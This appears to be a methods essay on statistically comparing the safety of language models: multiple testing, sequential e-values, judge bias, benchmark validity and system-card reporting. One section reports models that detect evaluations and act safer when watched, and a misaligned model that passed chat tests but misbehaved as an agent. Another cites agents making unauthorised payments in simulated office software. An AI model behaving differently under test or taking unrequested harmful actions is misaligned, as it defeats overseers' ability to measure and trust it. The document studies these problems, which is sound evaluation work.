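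Suppose four models, A to D, fail on 4.0%, 4.6%, 6.4% and 9.0% of the same prompts, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1 percentage point. At each step, the test compares the largest difference, measured in standard errors, with a cut-off that depends on how many models remain.

| Step | Models | Largest gap | 5% cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 5.0 (A and D) | 2.57 | remove D |
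| 2 | A, B, C | 2.4 (A and C) | 2.34 | remove C |
| 3 | A, B | 0.6 (A and B) | 1.96 | stop |

The 95% model confidence set is A and B. The cut-off starts at 2.57 because four models form six pairs. With a cut-off of 1.96, at least one pair would show a significant gap about 20% of the time even if all four models were equally good. If C had failed on 6.2% of prompts instead of 6.4%, it would have stayed in the set, even though a paired test of A against C alone would give a p-value of 0.03.

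These cut-offs are exact only for normally distributed averages with equal standard errors. In practice, the distribution of the largest gap has no standard form, so *The Model Confidence Set package for R* (2014) estimates it by resampling the data. Another version of the test compares each model with the average of the remaining models instead of with each one separately.

According to Bauer, the chance of wrongly removing any of the best models is at most 5% in large samples. If a single model is best, the chance that it stays in the set approaches 100% as the data grow. With enough data, the procedure also removes every model that is not among the best, but a small suite can leave bad models in the set. For example, with a fifth as many prompts, the same four failure rates would have standard errors of 2.24 points. The largest gap would then be 2.2 standard errors, and all four models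 would stay.

A ranking would put A, B, C and D in that order in either case. The confidence set also shows that the order of A and B may be luck, so a buyer could reasonably choose B if it is cheaper. With the smaller suite, the set could not even rule out D as the best model. But being in the set does not show that a model is as good as the best, which would take an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

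Many models can share the lead on a real leaderboard. In the question-answering part of *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector with 39 ranked models, the top model could not be distinguished from 15 others. In the summarisation part, the top model could be distinguished from all the others. The benchmark forms these groups by checking whether the models' separate confidence intervals overlap. This ignores pairing, so a paired analysis might have split the group of 16.

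*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed, energy use and memory use of working programs that 13 models wrote for two collections of problems. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat on any measure in either collection. This standard is demanding because each model faces 12 rivals on three measures and two collections, or 72 comparisons. A model as good as the leader could easily lose one of them by chance unless the significance cut-off allows for the number of comparisons.

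For readers who still want ranks, a report can give each model a range, such as second to fifth. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates such ranges by combining a small number of human judgements with a much larger number from a strong language model.

### Better on some suite or no worse on any

A developer who wants to claim that "the candidate is safer on at least one suite" has to correct for the number of tests, because one good result is enough for the claim and every extra suite is another chance to make it falsely. The claim that "the candidate is no less safe on any suite" doesn't need this correction.

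The second claim requires the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test on every suite. No correction for multiple testing is necessary. If the candidate is worse than the margin allows on one suite, the claim is false, and the developer can make it only if the candidate passes that suite's test. With a 95% interval, that happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring the candidate to pass the other eleven tests can only lower that chance.

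The difficulty is power. If the models are equally safe and each of twelve independent tests has 80% power, the candidate passes all of them only

0.8<sup>12</sup> = 7%

of the time. Raising this to 80% requires 98.2% power on each suite. With a margin of 1 point and models that disagree on 5.2% of prompts, each suite would need about 8,500 prompts instead of 4,100.

A developer without that many prompts might report instead that no suite showed a significant deterioration. This is a much weaker claim than non-inferiority on every suite, because a smaller suite is more likely to miss a real deterioration. If the candidate passes all twelve non-inferiority tests, the developer can then test for suites where it is better, applying Holm's correction only to those claims.

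### What an average hides

Averaging the twelve differences leaves only one test, so the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. The average is also much more precise than any single suite's difference. If each difference has a standard error of 1.02 points, the average has a standard error of 0.29, and the developer can detect a consistent improvement of 0.8 points with 80% power.

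But the average answers a different question. A candidate that is 2 points better on eleven suites and 10 points worse on the twelfth has an average lead of

(11 × 2 − 10)/12 = 1 point,

which is 3.4 standard errors from zero. If the twelfth suite contains requests for help with weapons, the significant improvement conceals the most important result. The weights matter too. An average over all prompts, with every prompt counting equally, lets the largest suite dominate, while an average over suites gives a prompt in a small suite more influence than one in a large suite. Neither reflects how much harm each kind of failure does unless somebody chooses the weights for that purpose.

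Reporting the worst suite alongside the average would reveal the problem, but the worst of twelve results is partly due to chance. If the two models were equally safe, the candidate's worst difference would still average about −1.7 points. A developer should therefore retest the worst suite on new prompts before concluding that the candidate has a specific weakness.

### Testing until the result is significant

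Even with one suite and two models, a developer can get many chances at a significant result by checking the results repeatedly. Suppose a test of 500 prompts gives a p-value of 0.08, so the developer writes 250 more prompts and tests again. The developer stops if the second result is significant, and otherwise may write a third batch.

In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated two equally good forecasters and applied a one-sided *t* test after 150, 300, 450 and 600 observations, stopping at the first significant result. The test wrongly favoured one forecaster in 12% of samples instead of 5%. Larger samples would not lower this rate, because it depends on how many times the test is applied. If testing continues without limit, an ordinary test will eventually show a significant difference between two equal models.

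If the developer plans in advance when to look at the results, a stricter cut-off solves the problem. Medical trials with four equally spaced looks can use a cut-off of about 0.018 at each, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A developer who wants to look at any time, or to add unplanned prompts, needs a method that stays valid however many times they look.

Such methods are easiest to understand as bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at even odds that the candidate will win each discordant pair, staking 30% of the current money each time, so a win multiplies the money by 1.3 and a loss by 0.7. If the candidate is no better than the reference, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds £1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is then at most 5%. If more than one gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped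 there, their average wealth would be more than £1, contradicting the limit on expected wealth.

The gambler's wealth at any moment is an e-value, and the developer can reject the null hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value. In the 500-prompt example, the candidate wins 18 bets and loses 8, so the final wealth is

1.3<sup>18</sup> × 0.7<sup>8</sup> = £6.50,

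which corresponds to a p-value of 0.15. An ordinary one-sided exact test gives 0.038. Even the best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, would have produced only £7.20. If the candidate kept winning in the same proportion, the gambler would reach £20 after about 42 discordant pairs, or 800 prompts. This is the price of being allowed to stop at any time.

The gambler may change the stake between bets, but must set it before seeing the next result. Henzi and Ziegel use the same idea for probability forecasts. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 plus the stake times the difference in scores, which is scaled so that the gambler can never lose more than the stake.

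E-values are also easy to combine across suites. The average of several e-values is an e-value even if the suites overlap, and the product is an e-value if the suites are independent. For example, if three independent suites each give an e-value of 3, their product is 27. This exceeds the threshold of 20, so we can reject the hypothesis that the candidate is no better on any of the suites.

### Confidence sequences and their cost

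Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, turn these bets into confidence sequences by keeping every value of the average difference that a gambler has not made enough money betting against. For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest version after *n* prompts extends on either side of the observed average by

√((*V* + ρ) ln((*V* + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / *n*,

where *V* = *n*, α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and ρ is a number the analyst sets in advance to make the interval narrowest at a chosen sample size. For 500 prompts, the interval extends at least 13.6 points either side, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary paired interval. It is so wide because it allows for losses that differ by the maximum amount on every prompt, while the two models actually differ on only 5% of them.

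Using the observed variance makes the interval much narrower. If *V* is the variance of the differentials times *n*, or 25.8 in the example, the interval extends 3.1 points either side of the estimate, from −1.1 to 5.1. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many prompts. This method relies on a normal approximation, and Coelho found that approximate sequences of this kind fail to control their error rate when the informative events are rare. Choe and Ramdas's main method also uses the observed variance but doesn't need the approximation, although its interval is somewhat wider.

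They tested the confidence sequence on FiveThirtyEight's and Las Vegas bookmakers' forecasts for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The bookmakers' odds were better on average, and from about the 10,000th game the 95% confidence sequence excluded zero in the bookmakers' favor. An analyst could have checked the results after every game without weakening that conclusion.

Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better on average, whereas Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Rejecting this stricter hypothesis shows less, because it is evidence only that the other forecaster is sometimes better. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. With enough data, a test would reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, although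 nobody should prefer those forecasts.

Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts at four European airports shows the difference. Its e-values and ordinary p-values mostly agreed. But for forecasts three days ahead in Brussels, the p-value for the average difference between two methods was 0.19, while the e-value against the hypothesis that the simpler method was always at least as good was above 100.

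For prompts drawn at random from a fixed population, the two hypotheses are the same because the expected difference never changes. They differ when a company monitors deployed models and the users or attacks change from week to week. The average difference is then usually more useful, though a safety team would also want to know about the bad weeks.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to many models. The set of possible leaders remains valid at every moment as new results arrive, which would suit a leaderboard that keeps adding questions.

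### Reusing a public suite

Anytime-valid methods allow repeated looks at new data, but they do not protect against repeatedly using the same data to improve the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 variants of the reference on the same 500 prompts, and none of the variants is actually safer. If the differentials have standard errors of 1.02 points and a correlation of 0.5, the best variant will lead the reference by about 1.3 points on average. With 100 variants, the average lead rises to 1.8 points, but in both cases it would disappear on new prompts.

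Building each variant on the results of the last makes this worse. Suppose the developer tests 20 small changes separately, each with no true effect and a standard error of 0.5 points. About ten will seem to help, by 0.4 points each on average. If the developer keeps those ten and their apparent effects add up, the final model will seem 4 points safer. Keeping only the best change would have produced an apparent gain of 0.9 points. The scores alone are enough to fit the model to the suite, even if the developer never trained on the prompts or read them.

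A developer who keeps the results of every variant can apply the reality check to the 20 separate models. The check is harder to apply to the combined model, because the developer chose its components after seeing the scores. For a public suite, nobody knows how many attempts other developers made or how much they learned from each other's published results, so no correction can account for either.

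The reliable solution is a second set of prompts that nobody used during development. The developer can try as many variants as they like on the public suite, choose one, and test it once on the new prompts with an ordinary paired test. If the developer makes further changes because of the result, those prompts have become part of development, and the next claim needs another set. An outside evaluator can keep a set usable for longer by keeping the prompts private and reporting only whether a model passed, since each report then reveals less about the prompts.

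### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the results. For a comparison of two models, the plan has to specify the suites, the judge, the loss, any margins, the number of prompts, the stopping rule and which results count as the main claim. Readers can then see how many chances the developer had to find a difference, which a finished report rarely shows.

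Planning the tests in advance can reduce the power lost to correction. If the developer names one suite as the main test, its p-value needs no correction, and the other eleven suites serve as background. Alternatively, the developer can list the suites in order of importance and test each at the 5% level until one shows no significant difference. The chance of any false claim stays at or below 5%, because a false claim can occur only if there is a false alarm on the first listed suite with no true difference. However, a nonsignificant result early in the list rules out claims about all the later suites, however good their results.

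Unexpected findings are still worth reporting. If the candidate is much worse on a suite that the plan treated as secondary, a developer should investigate even though the p-value no longer has its usual meaning. Registration cannot prevent a developer from running the tests privately and then publishing a plan that fits the results. Registration is most convincing when an outside evaluator holds the prompts and releases them only after the plan is public.

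## From a lower measured error to the claim "safer"

Suppose the developer has published a plan in advance, written 10,000 new prompts and run both models once. The candidate still fails on 4% and the reference on 6%. That difference is 8.8 standard errors from zero, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the result does not establish that the candidate is safer.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. "The candidate failed 400 times and the reference 600 times" is descriptive. "The candidate fails less often on prompts like these" is inferential, because it extends the result to a population. "The candidate is safer" is evaluative. The paper's analogy is a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one. A significance test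 supports the inference to other patients, but calling the new drug superior also requires judging that three-year survival is the right measure, rather than, for example, one that also accounts for side effects.

For the two models, the step from "fewer failures" to "safer" needs five premises:

1. The two scores estimate the same quantity.
2. The judge makes the same errors on both models.
3. The prompts represent actual use.
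4. The models behave in tests as they do in use.
5. The score gives severe failures enough weight.

A significance test checks none of these, and any of them can be false when the p-value is tiny.

### Whether the scores estimate the same quantity

Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be meaningless, however many patients took part. Such a comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which requires that the two population quantities be worth comparing. They separately require measurement validity, which is how accurately each score measures its quantity.

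Their main example comes from research on provoking models into harmful answers. One published study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival on 31%. But the 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and picking the one that looked most harmful, while the rival method had a single answer per request. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to some request, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. The two figures therefore do not show which method is more effective.

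To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study, which used a different judge, sent the same requests to the same model once each and reported 31%. The best of the 17 elaborate methods in that study reached 88%.

Sampling several answers to each prompt can also reverse a comparison between a predictable model and an erratic one. Suppose the reference always fails on the same 6% of prompts, while the candidate has a 4% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. With one answer per prompt, the candidate fails less often. With 20, it fails at least once on about 56% of prompts, while the reference still fails on 6%. The single-answer comparison is more relevant to ordinary users, and the 20-answer comparison is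 more relevant when an attacker keeps trying.

The models' settings matter for the same reason. If the developer tests the reference model on its own and the candidate model behind a safety filter, the difference in errors may come entirely from the filter.

### A judge that errs more on one model

A judge with the same error rates on both models shrinks any difference between them but cannot create one. If its error rates differ between the models, it can show a difference where none exists. Suppose both models truly fail on 4% of the 10,000 prompts, and the judge flags 90% of each model's failures. It also wrongly flags 2.5% of the reference's good answers but only 0.42% of the candidate's, perhaps because the reference tends to repeat a harmful request before refusing it.

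| | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 400 | 400 |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 360 | 360 |
| False alarms | 240 | 40 |
| Measured failures | 600 | 400 |

These numbers reproduce the 6% and 4% exactly, even though the models are equally safe. The judge correctly grades 97.2% of the reference's answers and 99.2% of the candidate's, which most developers would consider excellent.

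Using more prompts only makes the false result look more certain, because random inconsistency in the judge averages out while the bias remains. If the models disagree at the same rate, the false lead is 1.97 standard errors from zero on 500 prompts, 3.9 on 2,000 and 8.8 on 10,000.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed failures on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a report that two judges often mistook one style of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

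Kaplan assumes that a judge has the same blind spots when it rates a model before and after a change. This is plausible for a light fine-tune that doesn't change the model's style, but less so for models from two companies or for a fine-tune that teaches a new way of refusing.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If *f* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *a* its false-alarm rate on good answers, the measured failure rate is

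*m* = *sf* + *a*(1 − *f*).

Solving for *f* gives the correction:

*f* = (*m* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

For the reference, this is (0.06 − 0.025)/(0.90 − 0.025) = 4%, and it is also 4% for the candidate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

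The developer has to estimate *s* and *a* by having people label a sample of answers, and those estimates add noise. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how much for a test of whether one model's failure rate is below a tolerance. On the scale of the failure rate, the variance is approximately

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *f*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*h*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *f*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*h*<sub>0</sub>] / (*s* − *a*)²,

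where *n* is the number of answers that the judge scored, and *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of real failures and good answers in the human-labelled sample. More work by the judge reduces only the first term.

Suppose people label 500 of the reference's answers and find 20 failures. With the judge's scores on all 10,000 prompts, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone give the same standard error, so the judge's scores add no precision. Even an unlimited number of judge-scored answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.84. Feng and colleagues prove that correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough, and this condition is harder to meet when failures are rarer.

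Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average over all the answers and its average over the sample. The multiple depends on the judge's quality, so a poor judge has little influence. In tests by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their own method, although theirs shows more clearly what is wrong with a judge.

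The table compares the methods when people label 500 answers from each model, using different prompts for each. The true difference is zero.

| Method | Expected lead for the candidate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 2.0 points | 0.2 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.2 |
| Judge, corrected for each model's error rates | 0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 0.7 |

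The judge alone gives by far the most precise estimate, and the only wrong one.

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for both models. In the example, applying the average false-alarm rate to both would raise the false lead from 2.0 points to 2.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real data. It compares two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was truly more accurate by 4.8 points.

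| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected judge ranked the better model significantly behind the other, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Prediction-powered inference correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, where *s* − *a* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model and weakening the claim if the figure is low or differs between models, instead of looking for a method that gives a better answer. His questions test knowledge, so his results do not show how often judges of safety go wrong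 in this way.

When failures are rare, people can check the judge with fewer labels by reading only the answers it flagged. In the example, if people read 100 flagged answers from each model, about 60 of the reference's and 90 of the candidate's would be real failures. Multiplying these shares by the measured rates gives 3.6% for both models, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 points. This estimate is more precise than any of the corrections in the first table and uses a fifth as many human labels. However, it leaves out the failures that the judge missed, so the comparison is fair only if the judge misses the same share for both models. To check that, people would also have to read some unflagged answers.

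### Prompts that misrepresent use

Safety test suites can include harmless prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 requests that researchers had written for an earlier large study, intending them to break companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that the models were vulnerable. A model that sensibly answered these questions would score worse than one that refused them.

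Even if every prompt is valid, the suite may contain the wrong proportions of each type. For example, a 500-prompt suite might be half ordinary requests for advice on risky subjects and half deliberate attempts to get past the model's refusals.

| | Reference fails | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ordinary requests | 2 (0.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| 250 deliberate attacks | 28 (11.2%) | 15 (6.0%) |
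| All 500 prompts | 30 (6.0%) | 20 (4.0%) |

If only 1% of such requests from the public are attacks, the reference would fail on 0.9% of them and the candidate on 2.0%. The candidate has the lower overall failure rate only if attacks make up more than about 19% of requests. These figures are uncertain because there were so few failures on ordinary requests, but which model fails less often depends on the proportion of attacks, which the suite cannot measure.

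Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the analyst accounts for how common each kind of request is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known kinds of failure, using fixed prompts or other predetermined triggers. Another 33 search for new examples of a known problem, and only two look for problems nobody had anticipated. A candidate could therefore beat the reference on nearly all of these benchmarks and still have a new weakness that none of them would reveal.

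### Prompts taken from past failures

A test suite built from prompts on which one model failed is biased against that model. Developers still have good reason to keep such prompts, because they need to check whether the next model fixes the problem. In the original 500-prompt example, the reference failed on 30 prompts, the candidate failed on 20, and both failed on 12. A suite of only the reference's 30 failures would give failure rates of 100% for the reference and 40% for the candidate. With only the candidate's 20 failures, the rates would be 60% for the reference and 100% for the candidate.

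Running the reference again removes only part of this bias. Suppose two equally safe models face a pool of 10,000 prompts. The reference always fails on 100 prompts that the candidate always passes, and the reverse is true of another 100. On the remaining 9,800, each model has an independent 2% chance of failing. Each therefore has an overall failure rate of 2.96%.

The developer runs the reference once and keeps the prompts on which it fails, about 296. About 196 of these failures were due to chance, so when the reference answers the same prompts again, it fails on only about 104. The candidate fails on about 4. The rerun has removed the effect of chance, but the suite still contains all of the reference's weaknesses and none of the candidate's. The candidate therefore appears to be 26 times as safe, and no significance test on those 296 prompts would reveal the problem.

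Such a suite can still show that the new model no longer makes old errors. To compare the models fairly, the developer needs prompts chosen without regard to either model's results. The developer could instead use prompts that an unrelated third model failed, but these may favour whichever model is less like the third.

### One safety score or several

Safety suites also disagree about what a good answer is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied 192 language models on eight suites with 5,255 questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability of a safe answer is

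1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* (here not the judge's false-alarm rate) is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Among the 134 models with complete scores, a single common factor explained 47% of the variance between models in their estimated abilities on the eight suites, and three factors explained 77%. The three were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

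Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two suites of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore do better on the first two by refusing more requests of every kind. If the candidate's 2-point lead came from a suite of harmful requests alone, it might show only that the candidate refuses more often. Averaging over all eight suites would not solve this, because the average would count refusals several times and excessive refusals once.

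Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not validated properties of the models. The truthfulness factor, for example, includes Do-Not-Answer, a suite of harmful requests, along with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The factors also match the scoring methods. Language models judged all the suites in the refusal factor, other trained scoring programs judged the two in the truthfulness factor, and simple text matching scored the two in the contextual-harm factor. Some of the structure may therefore come from how the suites were scored. The researchers also say they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

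Even a single suite can mix several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results from 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of the leaderboard's four datasets of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left little room to separate the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Its 400 prompts include direct requests, requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

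Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them from the rest. Treating the three kinds of prompt as tests of separate abilities predicted the hidden results clearly better than assuming one general tendency to refuse. A 2-point lead on HarmBench is eight prompts. All eight could be requests for song lyrics or pages from novels, in which case a company worried about help with weapons would learn nothing from the lead.

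### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Models can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave more safely than usual. If the candidate does this more than the reference, the comparison is biased in the candidate's favour. Suppose both models fail on 6% of harmful requests in actual use, but the candidate detects one test prompt in three and always refuses when it does, while the reference detects none. If detection is unrelated to how hard the prompt is, the candidate fails on 4% of the test prompts (two thirds of 6%) and the reference fails on 6%.

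Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much models' results changed when the models were told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every question, the median increase in estimated ability was 1.69 on the θ scale. On a question with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the pass rate from 50% to 84%. The result doesn't show how often models change their behaviour without being instructed to.

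They also tried to detect the change from the answers alone. A model that is cautious only on some questions may pass hard ones while failing easy ones, which is an unlikely pattern for any single level of ability. A check for such patterns flagged 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm. It flagged 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout, because those answers looked like a safer model's. It also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

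Comparing a model's result with its own earlier ability caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. But a new candidate has no earlier record, and a record from previous tests would not help if the model had recognised those tests too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not try their methods on a model trained to evade them.

Kaplan reviews mixed evidence on the size of the problem. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on their behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model more safety training on chat-style prompts. It then looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. In Kaplan's own experiments, drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most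 like tests, but he could not rule out an effect.

Testing with more prompts of the same kind cannot settle this question. Prompts copied from real conversations are harder to recognise as a test. A developer with access to usage records can also check whether failures are as rare in real use as in the test.

### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Pass-or-fail rates count all failures equally, however severe, but 166 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely mainly or entirely on them. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Averaging severity grades is also a problem, because it treats a 10 as ten times as bad as a 1, which it may not be.

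*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) compares the whole distribution of scores instead of the average, using two ideas from finance. One is first-order stochastic dominance. In terms of harm, the candidate dominates the reference if, for every level of harm, its answers are no more likely than the reference's to be at least that harmful. Anyone who prefers less harm would then choose the candidate, regardless of how much worse each grade is than the next.

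Second-order stochastic dominance compares the average harm of two models' worst answers. The candidate dominates if its worst 1% of answers are no more harmful on average than the reference's worst 1%, and the same is true of every other share up to 100%. Anyone whose dislike of harm rises more than proportionally with its grade would then choose the candidate. For example, a model whose two answers have harm grades of 2 and 2 dominates one with grades of 0 and 4, although both average 2.

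Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers. The reference has 60 failures, all with a harm grade of 2. The candidate has 40 failures, 30 with a grade of 1 and 10 with a grade of 8. All other answers have a grade of 0.

| Answers included | Reference's average harm | Candidate's average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Worst 2% | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Worst 4% | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Worst 6% | 2.00 | 1.83 |
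| All | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The candidate has fewer failures and a lower average harm, but its worst answers are four times as harmful. Neither model is better on every measure, so the choice depends on how much worse a grade of 8 is than a grade of 2.

Exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample because it has to hold for every share of answers. Nitsure and colleagues therefore calculate a violation ratio. For each share, they add up the harm in each model's worst answers and square the difference between the two totals. The ratio is the proportion of the summed squares that comes from shares where the candidate is worse. It is 0 if the candidate dominates and 1 if the reference does. They estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap and correct for the number of pairs of models compared.

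To rank several models, they average each model's ratios against all the others. With two models, this means choosing the one with a ratio below 0.5. The candidate in the example has a ratio of 0.46, so it would rank first, even though its advantages over most of the range are small and its disadvantage in the worst 5% is large. It would not count as dominant under any of the fixed limits they also tried (0.08, 0.25 and 0.4). A safety team should therefore look at the averages for the worst answers as well as the ranking.

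In the paper's own tests, the ranking method changed the position of some models. Flan-T5 came sixth of 12 models on an instruction-following test when ranked by how often each model beat the others, but close to last when ranked by comparing distributions. On a test of toxic language with 200,000 answers from each of five models, first- and second-order rankings mostly agreed. The ranking changed more when the scoring program saw the prompt together with the answer, which moved Falcon from fourth place to second.

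With pass-or-fail scores, testing for either kind of dominance is the same as comparing failure rates, so these tests are useful only when the suite grades severity. The suite must also contain enough severe failures to estimate the averages over the worst outcomes, and few suites do.

### A narrower claim

These objections count against the unqualified claim that the candidate is safer. A narrower claim can avoid most of them, for example:

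*On 10,000 new prompts testing the company's policy on medical advice, with one answer per prompt at the product's normal settings, the candidate broke the policy on 2 percentage points fewer prompts than the reference.*

This claim does not cover persistent attackers or other kinds of harm. It also does not depend on how common the prompts are in real use, whether the models recognised the test or how severe the failures were. It still requires comparable settings and a judge that is fair to both models, but the developer can check these two conditions.

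Stewart and colleagues accept that claims about particular behaviours in HarmBench can hold even if its total score does not measure a general tendency to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise do not apply their criticism to red-teaming that looks for examples of harmful behaviour instead of measuring rates.

The drawback of the narrower claim is that it covers only the 10,000 test prompts, and people choose models for other uses. A clinic that wants to use the candidate still has to decide whether its patients' questions resemble those prompts. But the clinic at least knows what to check, and it can have both models answer a few hundred questions that its patients have asked in the past. If the candidate also does better on those, the clinic has evidence for its own use, though neither result shows that the candidate is safer for everyone.

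## Comparisons with a reference model in published reports and rules

Most papers that introduce a new test for language models compare the models' scores without allowing for chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results, and that figure counts papers that gave error bars but ran no test.

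The papers appeared between 2018 and 2024, so the share may have changed since. The review also left out tests that companies published without peer review. The figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The finding means that most of these papers give readers little help in telling which differences are real, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, warns against treating every reported difference as noise.

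Companies now report error bars more often, but readers may not know what they mean. Ian Arawjo, who writes the newsletter statsforevals, complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most companies draw bars of one standard error on either side of the score, often without a label. If two scores are independent and equally precise, the p-value for their difference is 0.16 when these bars just touch, compared with 0.006 when their 95% intervals just touch. The only report Arawjo found with labelled 95% intervals came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

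He also quotes Anthropic's label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which does not give the bars' width. If it means that Anthropic resampled the repeated answers to each problem, the bars include prediction noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

### What two companies' system cards report

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the models worked in simulated office software, and OpenAI counted how often they took harmful actions nobody had asked for, such as making an unauthorised payment. It ran the test with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval.

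The results table has no confidence intervals or sample sizes. The last column below gives the number of independent runs per model that would make each gap significant in an unpaired test.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 30 |
| Any harmful outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 160 |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 440 |
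| Service disruption, with policy | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1,010 |

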